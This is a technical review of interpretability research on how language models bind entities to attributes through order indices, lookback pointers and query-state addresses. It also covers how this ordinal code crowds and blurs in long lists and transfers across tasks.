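When the activations at the jobs are projected onto four PLS components learned from the main stories, the cosines between pairs of jobs show that jobs under similar relations have similar activations. The groups match the design in all three versions, and a random projection shows much less structure. If the code carried only order, the pattern of cosines would be the same in all three versions, because the jobs keep their places. The relation axis therefore encodes meaning as well as order.

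The design doesn't show how much of the effect comes from meaning. Similar relations are always next to each other in these stories, and the change from liked to disliked jobs often comes with a "yet" or a "but", so the activations may partly reflect how the text groups the jobs. Stories that alternate between liked and disliked jobs would separate the two explanations. If the first and third jobs then had similar activations, and the second and fourth did too, meaning would have to be the cause.

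## Where the order code sits in the network and how it is read

The grid of entities and relations was read from attributes in the text, the order direction from a box's letter in the question, and the fact addresses from the last token of the prompt. The model's computation differs across these tokens and across layers, so the studies are only partly comparable. The table shows where the main studies found or edited the code.

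| Study | Token | Layers | Model (total layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt | Names and countries in the text | All at once | LLaMA-30b (60) |
| Dai and colleagues (2024) | Box's letter in the question | 7–15 | Llama2-7B (32) |
| Dai and colleagues (2026) | Attributes in the text | 10–20 | Llama3-8B (32), Qwen3-8B (36) |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Items in the text | 12–19 | Gemma-2-2B (26) |
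| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Last token | 16–18 | Gemma-2-2B (26) |
| Prakash and colleagues | Characters and containers in the text | 20–34 | Llama-3-70B (80) |
| Prakash and colleagues | Drinks in the text | 33–38 | Llama-3-70B (80) |
| Prakash and colleagues | Last token | 34–52 | Llama-3-70B (80) |
| Zhou | Last token | 20; 22; 15 | Qwen2.5-7B (28); Gemma-3-4B (34); Llama-3.1-8B (32) |

Measurements on items in the text concern how the model labels what it reads, while those at the last token concern how it specifies what to retrieve. The three studies of the last token are the easiest to compare because they all changed the same activation before the model answered. The 2024 order direction falls between the two groups because it comes from an item in the question.

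Layer numbers are hard to compare across models without knowing each model's depth. Zhou's layer in Llama-3.1-8B is about halfway through the network, within the range for the last token in Llama-3-70B. In both Gemma models, the order information at the last token is about two-thirds of the way through. These positions agree only roughly, since Zhou chose layers where an averaged vector could steer the answer, while the other two studies copied whole activations.

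### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash and colleagues trace a question through the whole network. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. They explain the model's answer with a mechanism they call a lookback.

A lookback starts with a piece of information at an early token, called the source reference. The model makes two copies of it. One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model needs the payload. An attention head at that token matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the payload.

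The pointer and the address don't have to be equal to match, as long as the attention score is higher for the right token than for the others. The head then multiplies the activation at the chosen token by two matrices, W_V and W_O, which determine what the head copies, and adds the result to the activation at the later token.

This arrangement suits a model that processes the story before the question. At that point the model has no information about which drink it will have to name, so it labels both.

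In the example, Carla and the cup each have order index 2. Copies of these two indices at "coffee" form an address, and coffee's own index, also 2, is the payload. The copies that reach the last token from the question form the pointer. The first lookup, the binding lookback, returns coffee's index. The second, the answer lookback, uses that index as its pointer and fetches the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested these steps by copying activations between stories, using 80 story pairs for each test. Without an edit, the right answer in the example is coffee.

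| Activations replaced | Layers with the clearest effect | New answer | Inferred content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers in the story, with the drinks' activations held fixed | 20–34 | Beer | Source references |
| Drinks in the story | 33–38 | Beer | Address and payload of the binding lookback |
| Last token | 34–52 | Beer | Pointer of the answer lookback |
| Last token | After 56 | Tea, the answer to the other story | The answer itself |

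In the first test, the drinks' activations have to stay fixed because changing the characters' and containers' indices would otherwise affect both the address and the pointer, and the two would still match. When Prakash and colleagues let the model recompute those activations, the edit no longer changed the answer reliably. Exchanges on both sides similarly cancelled out in the label-swap experiment.

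For the second test, the other story contains the same two sentences in reverse order. The new activation at "beer" therefore comes from a "beer" in second place, so the indices change but the word doesn't. The account doesn't explain why this edit works best only up to layer 38, because the answer lookback takes place between layers 52 and 56 and should still find the exchanged indices at the drinks. Other tokens, such as the full stops, may hold copies of them by then.

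Each story has only two drinks, so if an edit steers the model away from coffee, beer is the only other drink in the story. The switch to beer is still informative because the instructions also allow the model to answer "unknown". Prakash and colleagues repeated the tests in Qwen2.5-14B on stories with three characters and found the same mechanism.

### How the index reaches the last token

Suppose the question is what Carla believes is in Bob's bottle. No drink token has both Carla's index and the bottle's index in its address, and the right answer is "unknown". When Prakash and colleagues changed the character index at Carla's name in the question, the model named a drink instead. They got the same kind of result at the container token, so the pointer seems to pass through both tokens on its way to the end of the prompt.

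Gur-Arieh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by blocking attention in Gemma-2-2B. When they stopped the last token from attending to the item in the question at layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98 to 37 percent. It fell to 8 percent when they also blocked attention to the token after the item, but by only one percentage point when they blocked attention to that token alone. Most of the information therefore comes directly from the item, and a little comes through the token after it.

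The model can also retrieve an answer using the identity of the item in the question, so it does not always need that item's order index. In one set-up, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even when the item could not attend to any of the items in the text, and so could not have recovered its order index from them.

The two indices can also come from different parts of a question. For the prompt that pairs Sean with Perm and then asks about Jose, Dai and colleagues propose that "Perm" supplies the relation index and "Jose" the entity index, and that the two combine at the last token to specify a cell of the grid. Edits that shifted the indices worked at "Perm", "Jose" and the last token.

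Prakash and colleagues also tested what happens when an edit changes only the pointer or only the address. Some of their stories include a sentence stating whether one character can see what the other does. They took activations from a story where the character can see, copied them into a story where the character can't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the visibility sentence's activations changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither edit worked alone, but copying both sets together did. Prakash and colleagues infer that in these middle layers the sentence holds an address and the later tokens hold a pointer, and that both must change together to match.

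Evidence that attention heads do the matching is less direct. Prakash and colleagues compared the heads' query matrices with the subspace that holds the answer pointer and found the strongest alignment in later layers, where they propose the lookup happens. A head aligned with this subspace may not use it, so intervening on individual heads would be a stronger test.

### From an address to an answer

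Zhou follows the query state through the layers of smaller models. The paper calls these layers blocks and numbers them from zero. For one set of names and foods, the person named in the question explains 93 to 99 percent of the variation among query states at the first block. That share falls to zero as the fact address appears. The address explains the most at block 18 in Qwen, 19 in Gemma and 9 in Llama, and the food that answers the question does so in later blocks.

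To find out what later layers can use, Zhou compares two edits at every block. One adds an ordinal vector estimated separately for that block. The other replaces the whole query state with one from a different text, the donor, whose question is about a fact in a different place. The model should give the food at that place in the receiving text if the copied state contains only an address, or the donor's food if it contains the retrieved answer.

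One pair of texts in Gemma shows both results. The question in the receiving text is about its first fact, and the answer is "apple crumble". The question in the donor text is about its second fact, and the answer is "baked trout". After a copy at block 22, the model answers "pear tart", the second dish in the receiving text. After a copy at block 33, it answers "baked apple crumble", which joins the first word of the donor's answer to the receiving text's original answer.

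At the blocks chosen for the main tests, donor states lead the model to answer with the fact at the donor's place in the receiving text in 80.9 percent of cases in Qwen, 72.0 percent in Gemma and 51.3 percent in Llama. When the donor's question concerns the same place as the original question, the same target answers appear in only 1.7, 13.9 and 6.1 percent of cases. Ordinal vectors, which are averaged differences, reach 55.5, 44.3 and 25.8 percent on these prompts, so they transfer much of the address but less than a whole state does.

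The vector stops working first. In Gemma, its success rate falls from 44.3 percent at block 22 to zero at block 23, where copying a donor state already produces the first token of the donor's answer in 67.0 percent of cases. Llama has a longer intermediate stage. From block 17 to 21, the vector selects the intended fact in under 1 percent of cases, while whole donor states still do so in 30 to 36 percent. Zhou concludes that the query state first contains an address in a form shared by all texts, then an address that only whole states can transfer, and finally the answer's content.

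The stages overlap because Zhou classifies each block separately by thresholds on these rates. The evidence for the last stage also comes from the first token of the answer. Complete donor answers are rare at every block, at most 9.8 percent in Gemma and less in the other two models. The edit changes only one token's activation, so the model still has access to the receiving text when it generates the rest of the answer.

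### Why a subspace can fail at the next layer

A layer adds the output of its attention step, and then the output of a feed-forward step, or MLP, that processes each token separately. For the activation x at one token,

x(next layer) = x + attention output + MLP output.

This formula does not remove the old address, so the address can remain in the activation after the model has used it, and a probe might still find it there. But editing the address after the lookup cannot change which fact the model retrieves.

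In Zhou's experiment, estimating a new vector at the next block doesn't help. Suppose the query state has changed from c_C + a_p, the offset plus the fact address, to

c_C + g(x_p),

where x_p is the food in the p-th fact and g(x_p) is a vector for that food. The average change between questions about two facts is then

average of g(x_p′) − average of g(x_p).

This is close to zero because, across many texts, the same kinds of food appear in both places. Each state contains a usable answer, but averaging removes it. That would explain why the vector fails completely at block 23 in Gemma, while copying the model's own state for the other question about the same text still works in 96 percent of cases. The share of variation that order explains also falls, from 29 percent at block 22 to 5 percent at block 23.

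Gur-Arieh and colleagues found an equally sudden change in Gemma-2-2B. They copied the last-token activation from a text in which Ann loves cod into a run on a text that doesn't mention cod. When they copied it at the last layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", but when they copied it one layer later, it did. The activation had therefore changed from a reference that the model could resolve only with the original text to the answer itself.

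The intermediate stage in Llama needs a different explanation, because the copied states still select facts by their place. Perhaps the address has combined with something specific to each text. The invented two-coordinate states below show how averaging could then fail.

| Text | First fact | Second fact | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| B | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

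The average change is (0, 0), so the ordinal vector is zero. But in both texts, the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the first fact and −1 for the second. If later layers respond to this product, copying the whole state (1, −1) from B into A selects the second fact. Zhou's results show only that whole states still carry the address after it is no longer a difference shared across texts; they don't establish that Llama uses such a code.

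The opposite mismatch occurs in early layers. Order is already readable at the last token, but even substituting the model's own state from another question does not change the answer. This is probably because later layers bring the original information back from the question's other tokens, which are unchanged. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' blocking experiment fits this explanation, since much of that transfer in Gemma-2-2B happens between layers 11 and 16.

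### Slots for the current and previous entity

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked in *Slot Machines* whether a single token can hold information about two entities at once. Their 10,000 prompts each describe eight characters, with four sentences per character that imply one of 15 traits, such as calm or brave. They took the activations at the full stops from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B.

A standard probe has one set of weights for each trait. Bogdan and Lindsey trained several such classifiers, which they call slots, together with a router for each character that determines how much each slot counts. For character e and activation h, the predicted trait probabilities are

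softmax(α₁ W₁ᵀh + … + α_K W_Kᵀh),

where W_k contains the weights of slot k, and the router computes the shares α from h. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The slots can learn different directions for the same trait, and nobody tells the probe in advance what each slot is for.

The probe's average accuracy over all characters and later full stops is 29.7 percent with one slot, 47.0 percent with two, and 56.3 percent with four. One slot specializes in the character whose description the model is reading, and another in the previous character. The probe identifies the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous one's well. Its accuracy drops for characters further back, except for the first character.

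The weights of the two slots have a correlation of only 0.11, so the slots read largely separate directions. "The current character is calm" and "the previous character is calm" are different signals, and one full stop can contain both.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested what the model does with them, using lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." In one test, they asked the model who came after Alice, and the right answer was Bob. In a second list, Alice and Carol swapped places, so David came after Alice. Copying the activations at Bob and David from the second list into the first made "David" more likely and "Bob" less likely. Changing only the key vectors had a larger effect than changing only the value vectors, as expected if attention finds Bob using the information that Alice came before him. In the lookback account's terms, the previous entity's name serves as an address and Bob's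 name as the payload.

An order index can't explain this result, because Bob and David have the same places in both lists. The copied information must be about who came before them. The model could also use order, by taking Alice's index and moving one place on, but the experiment doesn't measure how much that would contribute.

In a second test, the model had to say whether any neighbouring characters have opposite traits. Adding the direction for "the previous character is uncool" at the word "cool" made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the opposite edit made it less likely. The edits worked when Bogdan and Lindsey applied them to the input to the MLPs but not to the keys and values, so the comparison seems to happen at the second character's token.

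The previous-entity slot has almost no effect on simple retrieval. When the model has to say whether anyone in the list is tall, changing Alice's own tokens changes the answer, but changing Bob's tokens does virtually nothing, even though a probe can read Alice's trait from them. The same is true when the model has to name the tall character.

These results don't conflict with an order code. The probe predicts traits, so it wouldn't reveal an order index that was present at the same full stop. The slots are also relative. Bob is the current entity in his own sentence and the previous one in Carol's, but his order index stays the same. Bogdan and Lindsey treat a shared "first entity" label as a known way of linking a name with its attribute. Their retrieval tests show that the model gets Alice's trait from her tokens, but not whether it finds those tokens by her order index, her name or the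 trait in the question.

Their last experiment shows a limit that the lookback account would predict. In the prompt, Alice prepares and Bob consumes food, while Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks. If binding only places indices together at one token, "food" and "drinks" both receive the indices of Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming, which don't determine who prepares which. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on these sentences, and several larger models often failed too. Most models were nearly perfect when each statement had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded even with the combined sentences. They may store each person and action as a unit, or spread the two statements over neighbouring tokens, but Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine their activations to find out.

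## How the order code blurs in long lists

In Zhou's lists of eight facts, the last two fact addresses are much closer together than the first two. The last gap is 44 percent as wide as the first in Qwen, 13 percent in Gemma and 25 percent in Llama. If a model finds facts by their addresses, it should confuse later facts with their neighbours more easily.

### Later addresses crowd together

Zhou tested whether the crowding depends on the length of the list by cutting the texts off after two, three or more facts. The remaining addresses hardly moved. Excluding the last fact of each shortened list, the vector from the first address to a later one kept nearly the same direction (median cosine 0.99), and its length changed by at most 8 percent. In Gemma, the second, third and fourth gaps between addresses are about two-thirds, two-fifths and one-fifth as wide as the first, however many facts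 follow.

The width of a gap therefore depends on how far it is from the start of the list, not the end. A model that labels each fact as it reads would produce this pattern, because at the fourth fact it has no information about how many more are coming. An extra fact adds another address at the crowded end without moving the earlier ones closer together.

Zhou's nearest-address calculation for two facts extends to longer lists, where it gives limits instead of an exact probability. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in the query state, n the number of facts and d the distance from the target address to its nearest neighbour. The probability of reaching the target then lies between

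1 − (n − 1) Q(d / 2σ) and 1 − Q(d / 2σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The upper limit holds because noise that carries the state more than halfway to the nearest neighbour always causes a mistake. The lower limit adds up the chances of such a mistake for all n − 1 other addresses, as if each were as close as the nearest.

As an invented example, suppose four addresses lie on a line at 0, 4, 6 and 7, and σ is 1. On a line we can also calculate the exact probability.

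| Fact | Address | Distance to nearest neighbour | Lower limit | Upper limit | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 52% | 84% | 82% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 7% | 69% | 53% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 7% | 69% | 69% |

The third and fourth facts are equally close to their nearest neighbour, but the fourth has a neighbour on only one side. The order code can therefore be weakest before the end of the list, even though the gaps between neighbours keep shrinking.

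The success rate of steering follows a similar pattern. In Qwen, ordinal vectors reach the first fact in 82 to 95 percent of cases. The rate falls towards the middle and rises again at the last fact in eight of the nine combinations of model and list length. As the list grows from four facts to eight, the overall rate drops from 76 to 34 percent in Qwen, from 48 to 21 percent in Gemma and from 20 to 7 percent in Llama. The strong correlation between an address's distance to its nearest neighbour and the success of steering comes from these rates.

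These models can still find the facts despite the crowding. When Zhou replaced the query state with the model's own state for the target question, the success rate stayed high at every list length. That state contains more than an averaged address, and the additional information may help the model pick out the right fact.

### Two other routes to the answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues identify two kinds of information that a model uses in addition to a group's place in the list. They call retrieval by place the positional mechanism, where "positional" refers to order of mention, not token position. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find the group that contains it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

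Their example with Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim separates the three. The question about the first text is what Tim loves. In a second text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. The query state from the second text is copied into the run on the first.

| Mechanism | What the copied state specifies | Matching group in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second group | Joe loves jam | Jam |
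| Lexical | "Ann" | Ann loves ale | Ale |
| Reflexive | "Pie" | Pete loves pie | Pie |
| None, if the edit has no effect | – | Tim loves tea | Tea |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions such as "Who loves tea?", which the lexical one can't answer. "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text, so the activation at "Tim" contains nothing about tea for a search to match, but the activation at "tea" can contain a pointer to "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the word "tea" in the question picks up this pointer and passes it to the last token, where attention uses it to find the name. When they stopped the repeated word in such questions from attending to its earlier occurrence in the text and to the token after that, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell to 6 percent.

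The mix of mechanisms therefore depends on which item the question asks for. Most of the tasks have three items in each group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". Besides position, the model relies mostly on the reflexive mechanism if the question asks for the first item, on the lexical mechanism if it asks for the last, and on both if it asks for the middle one.

The researchers tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of these models on all ten of their tasks. In the middle of lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism explains only about 20 percent of the answers, and many of the remaining answers match none of the three predictions. These unmatched answers become rarer with distance from the place that the copied state specifies. The 20 percent figure counts only exact matches, so it understates the influence of order,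 which still narrows the answer down to the groups near that place.

The 20 percent also does not measure accuracy, because the edit is designed to make the mechanisms point to different groups. In an ordinary prompt, they all point to the same group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer that both predicted. In another test, they chose second texts whose name or answer word did not appear in the first text, so the corresponding mechanism had nothing to find. The model then relied on position, and its answers spread out around the intended place.

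### A bell curve and two spikes

A formula combines the three mechanisms. Let p, l and r be the numbers of the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of the candidate answer in group i is

Y_i = w_pos N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) [i = l] + w_ref(r) [i = r].

N is the Gaussian bell curve centred on p, and a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Each of the other two mechanisms therefore adds a single spike, whose height depends on the place of its target. The width of the bell curve also varies with place:

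σ(p) = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ.

The fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, widest in the middle and somewhat narrower at the end.

The positional weight w_pos is the same everywhere, so the formula has to explain the weak middle through the width alone. It can, because the area under a bell curve is fixed, and a wider curve is also lower. Here is an example with an invented weight of 10 and a lexical spike of 3:

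| Place in list | Width σ | Positional score at intended place | Positional score one place away | Lexical spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | 0.5 | 7.98 | 1.08 | 3 |
| Middle | 3 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 3 |

Near the start of the list, the positional score easily outweighs the lexical spike. In the middle, the spike outweighs the positional score, which barely differs between the intended group and the one next to it. Without the spike, the model would often answer from a neighbouring group.

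Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers in a task about musicians. They ran 150 edits for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in lists of 20 groups and averaged the resulting probabilities. The formula has 44 adjustable numbers. They compared its predictions with these averages, including those for combinations held out from the fitting. The similarity score is 1 if the predicted and measured distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

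| Version | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 |
| Bell curve replaced by the model's measured positional scores | 0.97 |
| Bell curve replaced by a single peak | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

The drop from 0.95 to 0.85 is the clearest evidence that the positional signal is broad, because the other two terms are still present. Leaving out either of those terms lowers similarity mainly where the model relies on it. Without the reflexive term, similarity is 0.69 for questions about the first item but 0.92 for questions about the last. Without the lexical term, it is 0.94 for the first item and 0.75 for the last.

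Exact position scores 0.44, lower than treating all groups equally. This doesn't make order useless, because the measure heavily penalizes a prediction that puts all its probability on one group when the model spreads its answers. For example, if the model gave the intended group a probability of 20 percent, the exact-position prediction would score 0.39. In Qwen2.5-7B, exact position scores higher, at 0.51 to 0.57, and the full formula scores 0.92 to 0.95.

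The formula leaves out some interactions. When the lexical target is close to the positional one, the lexical spike grows and the positional signal weakens, but when the lexical target is close to the reflexive one, the lexical spike shrinks. The formula still fits well, which suggests that simple addition describes most of the behaviour.

Each fitted distribution is an average over 150 edits, so a wide bell curve could mean either that the positional scores are spread out in every text or that each text has a sharp peak that is sometimes in the wrong place. Noise in the query state, as in Zhou's derivation, would produce misplaced peaks.

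### More groups or more text

The positional signal could weaken in longer lists because they have more groups or because they contain more text. To separate these effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups to the length of a list of 20. Padding changed the mix of mechanisms little, and the mix still depended mainly on the number of groups. The positional signal is reliable throughout lists of three groups, which explains why earlier studies of two or three pairs found little evidence of other mechanisms.

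The researchers also tested longer texts by putting filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, with up to 500 tokens in each gap and about 10,000 in total. In Gemma-2-2B, the results changed little while the text grew to ten times its original length. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened. Exact positional answers and answers near the intended place became slightly more common, and the nearby answers spread further from that place. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, but it was still fairly strong in the second half.

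Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this combination of a weaker lexical signal and a noisier positional one could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long input less well than information from either end. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the demands of training tasks, not to a true loss of information. It finds that training on tasks that require long-term retrieval favours the beginning of the input, training on tasks that mostly require recent information favours the end, and training on both produces the weak middle. The two accounts are compatible if training teaches the model to keep the lexical and positional signals clearer at the positions it needs most often. Neither study tests whether it does.

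### What is left of the claim that order determines binding

For short lists, the claim holds up well against the alternatives researchers tested. In long lists, order is one of three signals. Order is enough to single out one group near the ends of the list, but in the middle the model needs a match on the question word or a pointer to the answer. Editing only the order subspace leaves those two signals in place, so it can't be expected to control the answer in the middle.

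A model that relies on order alone can fail on lists longer than those it was trained on. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch on texts that pair colours with shapes and shapes with items. The model had to name the item that belongs to a colour. Training texts contained at most eight objects. The model's accuracy was perfect on lists of that length but averaged only 37.2 percent on longer ones. The patching method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that the model retrieved items almost entirely by position.

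Buzeta and colleagues then trained the model on images of the same objects, where an object's position gives no information about the answer, and later mixed text back in. The model switched mainly to lexical retrieval, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 percent, even though its training examples never contained more than eight objects.

The switch of mechanism probably doesn't fully explain the failure. When the researchers instead spread out the text lists with meaningless tokens during training, accuracy rose to 57.5 percent while retrieval stayed mostly positional, so unfamiliar token positions must have caused part of the original failure. The experiment also tests places beyond the training range, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues find that order blurs in the middle of lists that the model can handle.

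Larger models also have trouble when a question identifies an item only by its position. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for the n-th letter in a list. With 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B was right 83.9 percent of the time when counting from the start but 16.1 percent when counting from the end, even though it could report the length of such lists almost perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last of four letters 27 percent of the time. By contrast, leading models are close to perfect at many tasks that require finding a fact by its content.

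The advantage of counting from the start fits Zhou's finding that fact addresses are fixed from the start of the list. But a question about "the third letter" also requires the model to turn a number into an address, which ordinary binding doesn't. The errors could arise in that step even if the addresses were precise. Reasoning before answering helps some models a great deal. Zhang and colleagues report an increase from 63 to 94 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

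### Does crowding cause the blur?

Crowding could explain the blur, but nobody has shown that it does. Zhou describes the crowded addresses as a geometric account of the noise that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, and says only that they may help explain weak retrieval in the middle of long inputs. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a group's place from activations, the first and last groups were easy to tell apart, while the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. Feng and Steinhardt had also shown, for two pairs, that moving labels close together makes the model guess. Closeness can therefore cause confusion, but their result doesn't show that it does so in the middle of a list of 20.

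The correlation between spacing and steering has another possible explanation. An ordinal vector changes the address in the query state but leaves any lexical or reflexive information about the original question in place. If the positional signal is weak in the middle for some other reason, this leftover information could restore the original answer. Counting how many failed edits keep the original answer and how many switch to a neighbouring one would help distinguish the two explanations.

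The filler experiment is harder to explain by crowding alone. In Zhou's lists, the early addresses are the farthest apart, yet with 10,000 tokens of filler the positional signal disappears mainly from the first half. Either long filler changes the spacing, or something else, such as weaker attention to distant tokens, adds noise.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested a related idea by predicting individual errors, first from the fact's place in the list alone, then from its place and how much the vectors at the entity names overlap. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, place alone scored between 0.59 and 0.84 in seven models, and adding overlap improved the score by less than 0.005. Wrong answers also weren't especially likely to come from neighbouring places. These results count against overlap between the names' vectors as the cause of these errors, but not directly against crowded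 fact addresses, which Zhou measured at the last token. Ravulapalli and Chadha's prompts also had 256 tokens of filler before the question, and the errors arose without any edit, so the three mechanisms were not in conflict.

A direct test would stretch the query states within the address subspace, so that neighbouring addresses in the middle of a long list lie farther apart, and check whether the model makes fewer mistakes there. Stretching the states in random directions should make no difference.

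In the closest existing experiment, from *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, models had to state how two objects in a photograph are arranged, such as which is on the left. The researchers trained probes to read an object's place from the image tokens and added the probes' directions to those tokens. This corrected 40 percent of Gemma-3-4B's mistakes and 54 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10 and 13 percent for random directions. A stronger order signal can therefore repair binding errors. But the questions concerned only two objects at a time, and the edit strengthened the whole signal without specifically separating neighbouring places.

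## Is the subspace the same across tasks and contexts?

Most experiments so far measured and edited the order code in the same kind of text. The claim that a model uses "the same subspace" for countries, foods and jobs could mean three things. The labels could differ in the same directions in every task. They could also have the same location, so that a formula for reading the order index in one task works unchanged in another. Or labels measured in one task could work when an experimenter inserts them into another.

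An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows how directions and location can vary independently. The formula 0.2x + 0.6y − 2.2 gives the correct order of the countries.

| Item | Average activation, countries | Reading | Average activation, foods | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 4) | 1 | (9, 4) | 2 |
| Second | (6, 5) | 2 | (11, 5) | 3 |
| Third | (5, 7) | 3 | (10, 7) | 4 |

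The step from the first item to the second is (2, 1) in both tasks, so adding it to a first food moves that food to where second foods are. But the foods lie 5 units further along the first axis than the other task's items, so the formula gives each food a position that is one too high.

We expect such shifts under the additive code, because the average content of countries probably differs from that of foods. That average cancels out of a difference vector, so the vector can transfer between tasks even if the locations differ. Testing whether the model can use the transferred label still requires an edit.

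Similar behaviour in different tasks is weaker evidence of a shared subspace than any of these. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mix of positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval in ten tasks with different subjects and sentence structures. But they measured each task separately, so a model could organize information the same way in every task while using entirely different directions for each.

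### Transplanting labels

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether labels from other tasks work in the capitals task, using LLaMA-30b and texts with three pairs. As in the erase-and-add procedure, they first subtracted the capitals task's own difference vectors, which left all three pairs with the same label. They then added another task's difference vectors for both names and countries, and asked about each person. Guessing would give the right answer a third of the time.

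| Source of the labels | Example of its texts | Accuracy | Average log probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 | −1.01 |
| Parallel | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 | −1.07 |
| Fruits | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 | −1.21 |
| Shapes | The square is green. | 0.71 | −1.18 |
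| Bios | About Alice: (a one-sentence biography) | 0.47 | −1.64 |
| None (zero vectors) | – | 0.30 | −1.86 |
| Random directions | – | 0.31 | −2.15 |

In the first row, the subtraction and the addition should cancel, so 0.88 is in effect the model's accuracy without any edit. Labels from the parallel task do almost as well. Labels from the fruits task recover about 86 percent of the accuracy lost when the labels are erased, and those from the shapes task recover about 71 percent.

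Accuracy falls as the tasks share less vocabulary. The parallel task uses the same names and countries as the capitals task, the fruits task shares only the names, and the shapes task shares neither. But the shapes task also differs in word order. Its questions name a colour and ask for the shape, so the colour corresponds to the person and the shape to the country, yet the shape comes first in the sentence. With so few tasks, one can't tell which difference matters. Measured by log probability, the shapes task even scores slightly higher than the fruits task.

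The biographies give the weakest result, probably because of how Feng and Steinhardt measured the labels. The model has to infer a person's occupation from a whole sentence, but the edits affect only the sentence's first token. Replacing a name in these texts changed the answers as expected, but replacing the first token of a biography did not, since the information is spread over many tokens. A difference vector measured at that token may therefore contain little of the label. It must contain some, because accuracy would stay at chance if the three countries still had identical labels. The difficulty of guessing occupations can't be the direct cause, since the model is answering questions about capitals here.

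The transplant shows that the capitals task can use the fruits task's labels, but not that the two tasks have the same labels. Suppose the second label in the fruits task pointed where the third label points in the capitals task, and vice versa. Bob and Thailand would then both receive the capitals task's third label, and Carol and her country would both receive its second. Each name would still match its own country, so accuracy would stay high. A stricter test would transplant only the name labels and leave the country labels as they were. The model would then answer correctly only if the second label in one task matched the second label in the other, and likewise for the other labels.

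### A task without transferable labels

A transplant can work only if the model uses abstract labels. In Feng and Steinhardt's multiple-choice task, tulu-13b instead binds each option word directly to its letter. The options come before the film review, so the model has to link letters to options before it can process the question.

This direct binding uses no content-free label that an experimenter could move to another task. The model may not need one because an option letter is already an arbitrary tag, so a second tag would add nothing. The experiment covers only one task and one fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show how common direct binding is.

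### Ordinal vectors in new texts

Zhou tested transfer at the last token of the prompt, where the fact address specifies which fact the question is about. Zhou took the ordinal vectors from lists with eight sets of names and foods and added them to the query states for 64 new sets. For example, one new list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth. If the question is about Petra, adding the vector from the first fact to the second should change the answer to "amaranth".

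Each list has four facts, so if an edit only suppressed the original answer, the model would often give the wrong one of the other three. Zhou tested all twelve moves from one fact to another, in 12,288 cases per model, and counted only complete answers.

| State at the last token | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original state plus ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Original state plus random vector of equal length | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% |
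| The model's own state for the intended question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

The last row shows the most that any edit to this one activation could achieve. The ordinal vector reaches 87 percent of that rate in Qwen, 56 percent in Gemma and 39 percent in Llama. So in Llama, most failures occur where a better state at the same token would have worked. Averaging over other texts loses something the model uses, but what remains transfers far better than chance.

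Copying a whole query state between texts also tests location. If the donor text has offset c_D and asks about fact p′, the copied state is c_D + a_p′, while the receiving text's own state for that fact would be c_R + a_p′. The copy should fail if later layers need the receiving text's own offset. But after such a copy, Qwen and Gemma usually select the fact at the donor's place, and Llama does so about half the time.

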